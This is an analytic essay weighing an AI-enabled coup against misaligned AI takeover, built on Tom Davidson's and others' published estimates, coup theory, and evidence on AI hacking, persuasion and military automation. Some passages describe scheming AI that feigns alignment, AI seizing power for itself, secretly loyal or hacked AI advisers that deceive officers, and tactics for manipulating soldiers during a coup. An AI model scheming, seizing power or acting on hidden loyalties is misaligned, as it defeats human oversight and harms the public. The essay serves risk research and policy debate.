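# Is an AI-enabled coup as likely as a misaligned AI takeover?

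## The two outcomes being compared

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power over a state by one person or a small group with the help of advanced AI. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend seize power for themselves, leaving no human in charge. Neither has happened. People who write about either one mostly have in mind AI that is better than the best human experts at skills that help in gaining power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer networks.

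Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford nonprofit Forethought, compared the odds of the two outcomes in August 2025 in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, said his figure for AI takeover was about the same, and called the number "very made up". Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as each outcome, and the boundaries are less clear than the names suggest.

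### Takeover by AI

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "AI takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. This excludes a future in which humans lose power without anything seizing it, because AI runs in so many places and makes the world so complicated that people can no longer understand or steer it. It also excludes humans using AI to gain power over other humans.

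The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, as Bales lays it out, needs two claims. The first is that some systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal, either because developers find goal-driven systems useful or because training happens to produce them. The second is that such systems will tend to acquire power, which in this literature means roughly anything that helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of end. For example, a system that runs a port and a system that searches for new drugs could both use more money, so one can predict, without knowing much about what either is for, that both will tend to acquire it. Bales doubts parts of this argument. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk, and he thinks even the most detailed versions of the argument fall well short of settling the matter.

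It might be tolerable for an AI with good goals to hold power, but nobody knows how to guarantee an AI's goals. This is the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what somebody intends. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and then test the result. A system can come out of this process with a goal nobody chose. If the fault is obvious, people will be reluctant to give the system anything important to run. Researchers are most afraid of scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing goals nobody meant to give it. Such an AI would behave well under testing and act on its real goals only when people could no longer stop it.

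Until 2025, most people who worried about AI and power worried about misaligned AI takeover. On the Future of Life Institute podcast that July, Davidson called AIs rising up against humanity the "traditional idea" and said his recent work was about something else. The earlier focus probably had several causes. Alignment is an unsolved technical problem, and it attracted technical people. Davidson told AXRP that a great many researchers had worked on goals that go wrong by accident and very few on detecting goals that somebody planted deliberately. Coups also looked like a danger that rich democracies no longer faced. And misalignment seemed like the more basic problem, because if nobody can make a very powerful AI follow orders, it hardly seems to matter who would give them.

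Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had already described the possibility that people would use AI to seize power in a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks, and Bales mentions it in his opening paragraph before setting it aside.

### Takeover with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the fullest treatment of who might stage such a coup, how, and what could prevent it. Forethought published the report in April 2025. According to its *About us* page, Forethought is funded by private donors and studies how to get through the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Davidson has described it as a would-be successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that did much to establish this kind of long-range thinking. He and Lukas Finnveden did most of the research for the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, but the report does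 not represent Open Philanthropy's views. Davidson also regards AI takeover as a serious risk, and when he introduced the report he argued that the two dangers have nearly the same structure.

| Step | Misaligned AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
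| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

If this is right, many arguments about AI risk don't affect the comparison. Arguments about whether AI will be able to overpower a government, or how soon, are reasons to raise or lower both probabilities. The columns differ at step 2, so the comparison depends on whether the most capable systems are more likely to end up with goals nobody chose or under the control of a few people. The parallel is imperfect because a president already commands an army and a civil service, and may need much less from AI than an AI would need if it started with no authority.

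Control over AI matters so much because rulers have always needed other people. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, cited the cliché that "no person rules alone". Vladimir Putin cannot collect Russia's taxes himself or carry the army's rifles. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse orders, leak information or work slowly, so a ruler has to keep enough of them content. AI systems that did these people's jobs would take that leverage away. Davidson and his co-authors trace the danger to three conditions: AI openly loyal to one leader, AI secretly loyal to one person or group, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use.

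Suppose alignment research succeeds completely, so that every AI system does exactly what the people controlling it want. A misaligned takeover is then impossible because its second step fails, but a coup is still possible. The coup's second step depends only on who is in control, and a perfectly obedient system will help a usurper as readily as anyone else. The 80,000 Hours interview starts from this assumption, that the alignment problem is largely solved, and still raises many concerns. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that a president's military AI would follow the president because of alignment, which his audience of researchers was trying to achieve.

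"Aligned" can mean obedient to whoever gives the instructions, or committed to something wider, such as the law or the good of society. An AI aligned in the second sense would refuse to join a coup. Obedience protects against a misaligned takeover but not against a coup, so someone who expects alignment to go well has to say which kind they expect before their forecast can be used to judge the risk of a coup.

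A coup is also possible when alignment fails. Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter might rely on AI systems that only seem loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power from the plotter. This sequence includes both a coup and an AI takeover, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count it once or twice.

### Military, executive and corporate coups

The coups in question come in three main kinds, according to who carries them out:

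- In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes the government.
- In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their own power, usually by steps.
- In a corporate coup, the leaders of an AI company use its systems to seize state power.

History is a much better guide to some kinds of coup than to others. Davidson and colleagues cite more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 in which soldiers or other elites used force or the threat of it. Few of those took place in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Executive coups have had more success in countries that once looked safe. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Corporate coups have almost no precedent. The closest he offers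 is the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country to suit its business, and he concedes that a coup by an AI company is more speculative.

The Venezuelan case also shows how hard it can be to say whether a coup has occurred. A military coup can be dated to a particular day, but when an elected leader fills the courts with allies, then the legislature, then rewrites the rules, no single step marks the coup. Davidson told AXRP that the concept is much fuzzier in such cases. The slowest cases are hard to distinguish from gradual power concentration, in which a few people come to control the decisions that matter through wealth, influence and automation, without any distinct seizure of power. Gradual power concentration is the human counterpart of Bales's over-complicated world, and a strict definition excludes both. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same future could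 therefore give different odds of a coup because only one of them counts the slow cases.

Davidson has sorted coups both by who commits them and, for 80,000 Hours, by method: subverting the existing military, building a new armed force of one's own, or dismantling checks and balances from elected office. The two lists only partly correspond, because either a company chief or a president might try to build a private army of machines.

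### One country or the whole world

Davidson gives figures of about 10% for both a coup in the United States and a misaligned takeover, which Bales defines as happening to humanity as a whole. Because the first outcome is national and the second is global, comparing the two figures requires a further argument.

Davidson suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to begin with an AI-enabled coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in superhuman AI. Davidson and colleagues list ways in which a country with superintelligent AI might come to dominate the others: it could stop them from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that upset the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or keep its economy growing faster than everyone else's. A democracy could do these things too, but Davidson thinks a United States without a coup would be unlikely to use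 its advantage to the full. Many of the groups that share power there believe in trade and democracy and wish other countries well, though a dictator could silence them. American companies competing to sell AI abroad would also drive down the price, unless a dictator forbade them to compete.

This is plausible, but it assumes the leading country is far ahead in AI. If two or three states had comparable AI, a coup in one of them would be a calamity for its citizens but might not extend beyond its borders.

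Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia run a very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders start from such a strong position, although he allowed that in China it might amount to cementing the existing system. An AI-enabled coup somewhere on Earth is therefore probably much more likely than one in the United States. A coup that ends in control of the world must be less likely than a coup somewhere, and may be much less likely. Davidson did not estimate the probability of a coup that ends in world control, which is the natural one to compare with the probability of AI takeover.

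### How likely, how bad, how much use

People also confuse three questions about a risk: how likely it is, how bad it would be, and how much good one more person could do by working on it. When Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups above AI-assisted terrorism, Filan asked whether he meant that coups were worse or more likely. Davidson said he had not thought about the comparison in depth, but gave reasons for both. On likelihood, he said that many people want more power and hardly anyone wants everybody dead. On severity, he said that a dictator might hold on to power indefinitely, while it would be hard for a biological attack to kill everyone.

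His ranking of coups and AI takeover likewise depends on the measure. He called them about equally likely but ranked coups "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance. After accounting for how few people work on coups, he put them ahead of AI takeover, meaning that an extra researcher would do more good working on coups. These rankings are consistent because importance combines likelihood with severity, and the value of an extra researcher also depends on how crowded the field is and whether the work can change anything.

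If AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup are equally likely but AI takeover is more important, then AI takeover should be the worse outcome. But Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues the opposite, because people fall far short of their own moral standards and future AI systems might come closer to meeting them. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the paper is about a human who has taken over the world, while the 10% is for a coup in one country, which might not lead to world takeover.

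## The published estimates and how they were reached

Davidson compared coups with AI takeover several times in 2025. He first did so in April, when he introduced the coup report and called the risk "comparable in importance" to AI takeover and much more neglected. This didn't imply that the two were equally likely, since coups that were half as likely as AI takeover but twice as bad would also fit that description. He gave numerical estimates in podcast interviews in July and August.

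### The July and August figures

Davidson gave the July figure near the end of his conversation with Gus Docker on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, rebroadcast the conversation as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He opened by giving Davidson's estimate as roughly 10% over the next 30 years, up from perhaps 2% without AI. That summary is fair but more definite than what Davidson said. Docker chose the 30-year period, more or less off the cuff, and Davidson answered that the risk was high and that he "would guess it's 10% or something". For existing political trends without AI, Davidson began with a few per cent and settled on about 2%. He also said he was thinking about the United States, which Labenz's summary leaves out.

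The 2% must be the chance that an ordinary coup ends American democracy, since the chance of an AI-enabled coup without AI is zero by definition. The 10% could be the chance of any coup in a world with advanced AI, in which case AI adds about eight percentage points. It could also cover only the coups that AI makes possible, in which case AI adds all ten and the total risk is nearer 12%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. Still, a misaligned takeover has no ordinary version to subtract, so a comparison of the danger AI adds should perhaps use 8% for a coup and 10% for a misaligned takeover.

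Davidson suggested watching how far the top AI companies are ahead of everyone else, how much of the government and the armed forces runs on AI, and who can see how the most dangerous capabilities are being used. But he said much of his worry came from the wider situation rather than from these indicators. He expected AI progress to keep speeding up while the US government showed no interest in regulating the companies, and he thought the president was already succeeding in enlarging his powers by clever legal means. He expected most of the indicators to get worse under those conditions.

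Docker then asked about the next five years, and Davidson found the risk too hard to put a number on. He said he would see no risk on that timescale without the possibility of an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress that begins once AI systems do AI research themselves.

In August, on AXRP, Filan asked Davidson how high the risk was for the United States, without specifying a period. Davidson gave the "very made up" 10% and added that his figure for AI takeover was "ballpark similar". Filan asked why the number was as high, or as low, as 10%. Davidson offered to explain it either by analogy with AI takeover or in its own right, and Filan chose the second. Because of that choice, the interview contains a sketch of an argument for the coup figure and nothing comparable for the takeover figure, although the claim that they are similar depends on both.

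For Davidson, a 30-year forecast and one with no end date may be nearly the same, because he expects the danger to pass. He told Docker that once AI runs the economy, the government and the military, and people have built it to preserve a balance of power, a coup could become impossible unless most of the public wanted one. If superhuman AI arrives well within 30 years, most of the danger probably falls within that period too. A reader who expects it in 2070 can't treat the two forecasts as interchangeable.

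### Two steps at 40%

Davidson began his explanation on AXRP with developments he considers fairly likely. Very few companies will develop superintelligent AI. A government could gain a great deal of control over how they use it if it tried. If no government tries, power will stay with the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. Chief executives will also probably want somewhat more power and use their AI to get it. As an example, he said Elon Musk was shamelessly altering the instructions behind the chatbot Grok to make it promote political views Musk liked.

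He thought two further steps were much less certain. At some point a company leader would have to do something egregious, such as having the company's AI made secretly loyal to one person. The leader might be unwilling to go that far, or the world might have recognized the danger by then and put checks in place. Labenz's introduction also reports that Davidson does not think anyone at the leading companies is planning a coup today.

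Second, the scheme would have to work, which is also uncertain. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone and robot. He also expects contractors to review the designs, and notes that the military already worries about foreign spies. Under those conditions, it might be impossible to build a hidden loyalty into all the systems. The plotter would also need to be confident that the AI was not secretly misaligned.

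He would not put steps like these above 50%, and he suggested 40% for each. Multiplying the two gives 16%, which he described as in the rough range of 10%.

The steps Davidson called fairly likely could account for the gap. The full product would be 10% if those steps had a combined probability of about 62%, which is roughly what two steps at 80% each would give. Davidson did not do this calculation and may have been rounding. He gave the number before the reasoning, and had already given the same number in July, so his own multiplication is better understood as a check on his intuition than as the source of it.

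The multiplication also works only if the second 40% is the chance of success given that somebody tries. A chief executive who could see that the plan was likely to fail would be less inclined to attempt it, so attempts should be more common in futures where the technical obstacles are low. A forecaster who separately estimates the chance that anyone would try and the chance that it could work, then multiplies them, will tend to get too low a figure.

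Small changes in the probabilities of the two steps greatly affect the comparison. The table keeps the takeover risk at Davidson's 10% and leaves out the fairly likely steps, as he did in his multiplication.

| Chance of each uncertain step | Coup by one route | Ratio to takeover | Coup by either of two independent routes | Ratio to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 0.9 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 40% | 16% | 1.6 | 29% | 2.9 |
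| 50% | 25% | 2.5 | 44% | 4.4 |

Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between 30% and 50% for either step. On a single route, a coup is slightly less likely than AI takeover if both steps are put at 30%, and two and a half times as likely if both are put at 50%.

### Adding the company and the president

The columns for two routes come from a point Davidson added as he finished his answer. He said the figure should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come through an AI company or the executive branch, and "maybe you actually just want to add those up".

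There is a good case for estimating the likelihood of an executive coup separately, which Davidson did not do. The steps he went through mostly describe a coup by a company. A president has less need for AI that is secretly loyal to him, because he can openly ask for military AI that obeys the commander in chief, and Davidson thinks current law might allow this. Executive coups also have recent precedents, and Davidson mentioned Venezuela and Hungary.

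Suppose both routes have a 16% chance of succeeding. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. This is lower than the sum, 32%, because adding counts twice the futures in which both would have succeeded. If the chances are instead 10% each, and still independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%.

The two routes are unlikely to be independent, since weak oversight and a very concentrated industry would help both a chief executive and a president. This affects the total less than one might expect. If there is an even chance that oversight turns out to be weak, and each route has a 32% chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't, then each route has a 16% chance overall and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. The two routes would have to succeed in almost exactly the same futures for the total to fall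 to 16%. However, a president who took control of the AI companies would shut out their chief executives. If the routes tend to exclude each other in this way, the total moves towards the sum of their separate chances.

Within about three minutes of calling the two risks similar, Davidson had sketched an argument that coups are much more likely. It would be a mistake to read too much into this, because a misaligned AI might also gain power by more than one route. If Filan had asked about those routes, Davidson might have raised his 10% estimate for misaligned AI takeover too after a few minutes of thinking aloud.

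Both outcomes need superhuman AI, so uncertainty about whether it will arrive cancels out of the ratio between them. But if Davidson marked down only one of the numbers for that uncertainty, the ratio is wrong by exactly the factor he applied. The rest of the uncertainty in the takeover figure does not cancel, and "ballpark similar" could easily cover anything from 5% to 20%. Combined with the range in the table, this allows a coup to be anywhere from half as likely as AI takeover to almost nine times as likely. Davidson's colleagues at Forethought would not all start from 10% either, as the philosopher William MacAskill, who works there, has listed AI takeover risk among the subjects on which its staff disagree.

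### Which countries count

Both 10% figures are for the United States, and a worldwide figure would be very different. Davidson gave no percentage for China and Russia on AXRP, but he called a coup there "worryingly likely" in the long run and said he sometimes felt a bit hopeless about preventing it. If we assume, only for illustration, that the risk is 30% in each of those countries, and combine this with 10% for the United States, the chance of a coup in at least one of the three is about 56%, provided the risks are independent.

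Counting coups in other countries would raise the estimate. Filan suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to places where a coup seemed likely. Davidson thought this would only delay such coups, because China would eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies. In the interview that Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, he also said that a United States far ahead in AI might cause coups abroad, for instance by giving a few politicians in another country exclusive access to superintelligent AI.

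The estimate depends on whether cementing an existing dictatorship counts as a coup. Davidson was inclined to treat it as an executive coup, and on that definition someone could reasonably put the chance of an AI-enabled coup somewhere in the world above 50%. If only the overthrow of a working democracy counts, the estimate would be much closer to the American figure.

### Coups and slower concentrations of power

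How much power the plotters gain also matters. Davidson told Docker that the AI of 2025 could probably monitor citizens and moderate the internet on a scale that would make existing democratic backsliding significantly worse. Giving one person complete control, with a robot army to crush resistance and machines to replace striking workers, would take far more powerful systems. His 10% is for "an AI-enabled coup", and he did not say how complete the coup had to be. A coup that gives one person complete control is the closer match to AI takeover, in which people lose control altogether, and it must be less likely than an AI-enabled coup of any kind.

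Rose Hadshar, who wrote the coup report with Davidson and Finnveden, would use a broader category than coups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that her article for its website on extreme power concentration began as an article on AI-enabled coups. She broadened it partly because people were likely to fight over the word "coup", and partly because she noticed that she cared more about other ways power could become concentrated.

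In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, relying on biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates are people the companies approve of. Nobody has a job, and voters support whoever offers the best handouts. A handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide where investment goes and shape what people believe. No one has cancelled a vote or sent in troops, so a forecaster counting coups would not count this scenario as one.

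In another scenario, AI changes where governments get their money. States that live on oil or diamonds often exploit their people, because they don't depend on their people's work or taxes. Hadshar expects that all revenue will eventually come from AI in one way or another, which could have the same effect on countries that are now democracies. Norway is an exception among oil states, possibly because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. If so, other democracies may be safe too. Another possible explanation is that Norway relies too little on oil to be affected. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, against 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

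She also takes seriously the possibility that one company or country could grow fast enough to end up with 99% of world production, though she thinks this would require quite a big intelligence explosion. She expects confusion to make all of these routes easier. Events may move too quickly for people to follow, those who are already powerful may have the best AI analysis, and journalists and judges may come to depend on AI systems that others have trained.

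Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, repeatedly objected that almost nobody wants this to happen. Retired and unemployed people can still vote, and most of today's rich and powerful would lose out if a few people got everything, so one would expect them to resist. Hadshar replied that people might not understand what was happening in time to stop it, and that the returns on capital might be so enormous that anyone in a position to object would be bought off. She also acknowledged that AI might leave the public better informed than it is today. Her replies describe ways resistance could fail without establishing how likely that is.

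Including the slow scenarios can only raise the human side of the comparison. If a coup has a 10% chance, and gradual power concentration has, say, a 20% chance in the futures where no coup happens, their combined chance is 28%. It may not be possible to separate a coup from gradual concentration. Hadshar expects power grabs to come often at the end of a long, messy process, when the world already looks very different and the group making the final move may be a new organisation of people and AI. She and Davidson differ less about this than the two definitions might suggest. He accepts that wealth and confusion matter, but she gives them more weight.

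A wider definition also counts more scenarios as AI takeover. Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others have written about gradual disempowerment, in which people steadily lose influence because AI does the work and shapes the flow of information. AI systems then gain power without having to seize it. Hadshar said researchers in this area had told her it was arbitrary to separate futures where people end up in charge from futures where AIs do. She largely agreed, but said she kept the distinction to make the subject easier to analyse.

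*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. If so, most of the slow scenarios can be counted as either misaligned takeovers or AI-enabled coups, and the ratio between the two will depend on how many go to each. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that scenarios fitting neither description are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It treats the likelihoods of those two as roughly the same order of magnitude, much as Davidson did on AXRP.

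### Estimates from other people

Labenz, introducing the rebroadcast, said that people using AI to consolidate power seemed "almost strictly more likely, at least in the near term" than AI systems displacing humans. He gave no number, and consolidating power is broader than staging a coup. The near-term claim is easy to defend, because a head of state can benefit from AI that excels only at surveillance or propaganda.

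The word "strictly" is harder to defend. It would be accurate if every AI takeover also involved people using AI to grab power, but an AI could seize power in a country whose leaders had no such ambitions. Labenz came to the subject by listening to Davidson on another podcast, so his agreement adds little independent evidence.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives forecasts that bear on both outcomes. He defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Given companies' current safety efforts, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way. Taken as 30% of the remaining 80%, that is 24%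 overall.

The 24% includes AIs that are partly misaligned, AIs aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, and disasters along the way, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Alexander does not divide it among them. If each had an equal share, abhorrent regimes would account for 8% and misaligned AI for 28%, including the 20% for AIs with the goal of eliminating humanity. Misaligned AI would then be more than three times as likely. Even if the whole 24% went to regimes, it would be only slightly more than that 20%.

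Alexander's figures are probabilities of terrible outcomes, whereas Davidson's 10% is the probability of a coup. Alexander thinks that even if a coup succeeds, things will probably go fine in most cases, because a dictator who was completely secure in a world of plenty would have no reason to be brutal apart from sadism. A successful coup followed by tolerable rule would count towards Davidson's figure but not Alexander's. Alexander could therefore accept Davidson's estimate, or a higher one, without changing his own.

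Alexander doubts that a company could stage a coup. The chief executive would need to conspire with members of the alignment team and with security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill his political enemies through subtle medical errors. He finds the government version scarier, although he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and stop it. If he is right about companies, the total risk of a coup in the United States is roughly the risk of one led by the executive branch.

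The hospital comparison is convincing as long as people do the work inside AI companies. It becomes much weaker if AI systems replace most of those people. In the company coup that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, the chief executive gives the order to AI systems, so there may be no person in the doctor's position to refuse it.

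## What a small group would need to seize power with AI

For an AI-enabled coup to happen, AI must be capable enough and a few people must control it. One of them must decide to use it to seize power, and the attempt must succeed. The new ruler must also keep power for the outcome to resemble an AI takeover, which people usually picture as permanent. Davidson thinks some of these conditions are much more likely than others.

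| Condition | Davidson's view in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capable enough AI exists | Plausible within five or ten years |
| A few people control it | Fairly likely |
| One of them chooses to act | Likely that leaders will want more power, much less certain that any will do something egregious |
| The attempt works | Uncertain for a company because of technical obstacles, easier for a president |
| The power lasts | Easy to believe once machines can replace soldiers and workers |

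### Why a few soldiers can win

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were about 400 attempted military coups in the second half of the 20th century and that more than 200 succeeded, few of them in mature democracies. Some succeeded with very little force. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981.

A coup can succeed even if the plotters have too few soldiers to defeat the army. Davidson explained why on AXRP, drawing on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to kill their colleagues and fellow citizens, so when someone attempts a coup, each of them tries to end up on the winning side, which is whichever side most soldiers join. Each soldier is therefore trying to predict what the others will do, and the plotters' main task is to change those predictions.

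Suppose an army has 100 battalions. Ten join a plot, and the other ninety would rather keep the government. Each of the ninety commanders knows only their own view. If they knew they all agreed, they would quickly crush the plot. The ten battalions take the radio station and the defence ministry and announce that the senior generals support them. Each of the ninety commanders hears nobody contradict this and concludes that resisting would mean fighting almost alone. So they all stay in barracks, which makes the announcement look true. The army ends up serving a government that most of it dislikes, and asking others what they think is now dangerous.

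The announcement has to be believable. A plotter who claimed that the whole country had always supported him would convince nobody. A common tactic is to call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, so that nobody objects.

The same theory explains why mature democracies have been so safe from coups. Where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal, a plotter would raise the alarm just by asking who might join. This protection is strong, but it depends entirely on what people expect each other to do.

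### Replacing the people whose consent matters

Coup plotters have always had to get soldiers to cooperate, whether by persuading them, frightening them or convincing them that the coup has already succeeded. An army of robots that simply follow orders would remove this problem, because each robot would obey regardless of what the others were likely to do.

Davidson said that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI to be loyal if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He was replying to Filan's suggestion that nearly all of it would have to be loyal. Military AI built to stay out of politics could therefore help a coup succeed, even though that design sounds safe. Similarly, in Singh's account, the coup succeeds because ninety battalions stay in barracks.

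In a partly automated army, human soldiers' expectations would still matter, and AI might help plotters manipulate those expectations. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army whose officers mostly rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack the adviser so that it tells every officer that the coup has broad support and is already over. This serves the same purpose as capturing a radio station, but each officer hears the news privately from a source they trust.

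A small group would need much less automation to seize power than to govern without the public's cooperation. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. Armies are also reluctant to fire on crowds of their own citizens, and workers can strike. An automated army would clear the streets when ordered to, but Davidson accepts that if only the army were automated, a coup in the United States would still bring the country to a halt. If AI could also do most civilian jobs, a strike would achieve little.

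### Venezuela and Hungary

Leaders who dismantle a democracy from elected office need consent too, and they usually start with a lot of it. Hugo Chávez came to power in Venezuela with a strong mandate for socialist reform. Under pressure, judges there later approved a new legislative body of doubtful legality. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government pressured the media and changed the electoral system until, Davidson told 80,000 Hours, people no longer really considered the country a democracy. He told AXRP that Hungary was perhaps the best recent example of democratic backsliding.

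Orbán then lost the parliamentary election of April 2026. Hungary now looks like backsliding that voters could still reverse, so it shouldn't count as a completed executive coup. Two countries are far too few to estimate a rate, but a forecaster who had counted both as successes should lower their estimate of how often such leaders succeed.

A leader who loses an election can stay in office only if enough officials, police and soldiers help him ignore the result. In Hungary, as in every country so far, all of these were people. If his police and soldiers were AI-controlled machines that obeyed him, he would have much less reason to accept defeat. The Hungarian result is therefore weak evidence about how hard an executive coup would be without human staff, though it is good evidence that such coups are hard to complete with them.

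Davidson finds it hard to see how a US president could quickly gain absolute power by lawful means. Amending the Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and senators face election only every six years. He thinks democratic backsliding might instead turn into something closer to a military coup. A president who had already weakened the courts and Congress could push through careless automation of the army and then use it to seize power.

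### Hacking

Published tests show how close AI is to some of the abilities a plotter would want. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to test whether advanced models can take them over. One simulation has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt.

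Public versions of AI models usually have safeguards against dangerous uses. A coup plotter inside an AI company might not face them. Davidson and colleagues expect that a chief executive could demand an unrestricted version of the company's best model.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard in tests of attacks on real software and hardware, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. OpenAI nevertheless said, before releasing Astra, that its preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected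 target when given only a general goal.

Seizing an army by hacking would be harder than any of this, because the plotter would have to break into many different military systems at about the same time while their operators fought back. Still, the success rate on the Hard challenges more than doubled from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so the difficulty of hacking is a weaker reason to think a coup is unlikely than it was at the start of 2026.

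### Persuasion

Researchers have tested AI persuasion in unusually good experiments, with mixed results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also persuaded 48% of those who initially opposed the policy, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

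The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

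All of these people had agreed to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people haven't agreed. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

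The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The hidden persuasion mostly failed because basic income seldom came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

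Davidson had told 80,000 Hours that he doubted AI could persuade anybody of anything, but he thought secretly loyal assistants might slowly nudge the millions of people who trusted them. The experiment counts against such gradual persuasion, at least while people mostly ask chatbots about things other than politics. Someone who asked an assistant about politics every day would hear the argument far more often.

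Neither experiment tests the kind of persuasion that matters most in Singh's theory. An officer deciding whether to resist a coup has to judge what other officers are doing, perhaps within an hour, and a false report from a trusted source could sway that judgment without changing the officer's politics. Changing political opinions matters more to an elected leader trying to win the next vote.

### Military automation

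Military AI matters most to the coup estimate, but it is also the least advanced of the abilities a small group would need. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with it: building it to obey one person, planting a secret loyalty in it, hacking it, or secretly producing a new force. The first three work only if the armed forces already use many weapons that can operate without people. In April 2025 they wrote that existing systems were neither autonomous enough nor common enough for a coup by hacking. Military AI at the time followed its operators' orders, and the operators were responsible for obeying the law.

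By the end of 2026, no country had replaced its infantry with machines. Better AI models alone will not change this, because an army still has to choose the equipment, buy it, test it and train with it. Davidson and colleagues expect competition between countries to speed up the process, especially once AI is designing the weapons. Until machines replace infantry, anyone trying to take over the United States with AI would need many human soldiers to help, or at least to stand aside.

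### Control by a few people

Davidson expects only a few developers to build the most capable AI. Training costs keep rising, and once a company has paid them it can serve extra customers cheaply, which favours very large firms. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. The coup report also lists evidence against this consolidation. In one dataset of the most expensive models, the number of groups building them rose from four in the years up to 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. Developers who are behind can often copy an advance for much less than it originally cost, and thieves might steal a finished model. Davidson and colleagues consider these reasons weaker, but they are forecasting consolidation after a period in which the number of developers grew.

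Control could also pass to fewer people inside a company. Hundreds of people now help develop a leading model, and any of them might notice something wrong and report it. If AI took over their work, a chief executive could direct the development of the next model almost alone. Davidson estimated for 80,000 Hours that someone who diverted 1% of such a company's computing power might have the equivalent of a million very able people working out how to seize power.

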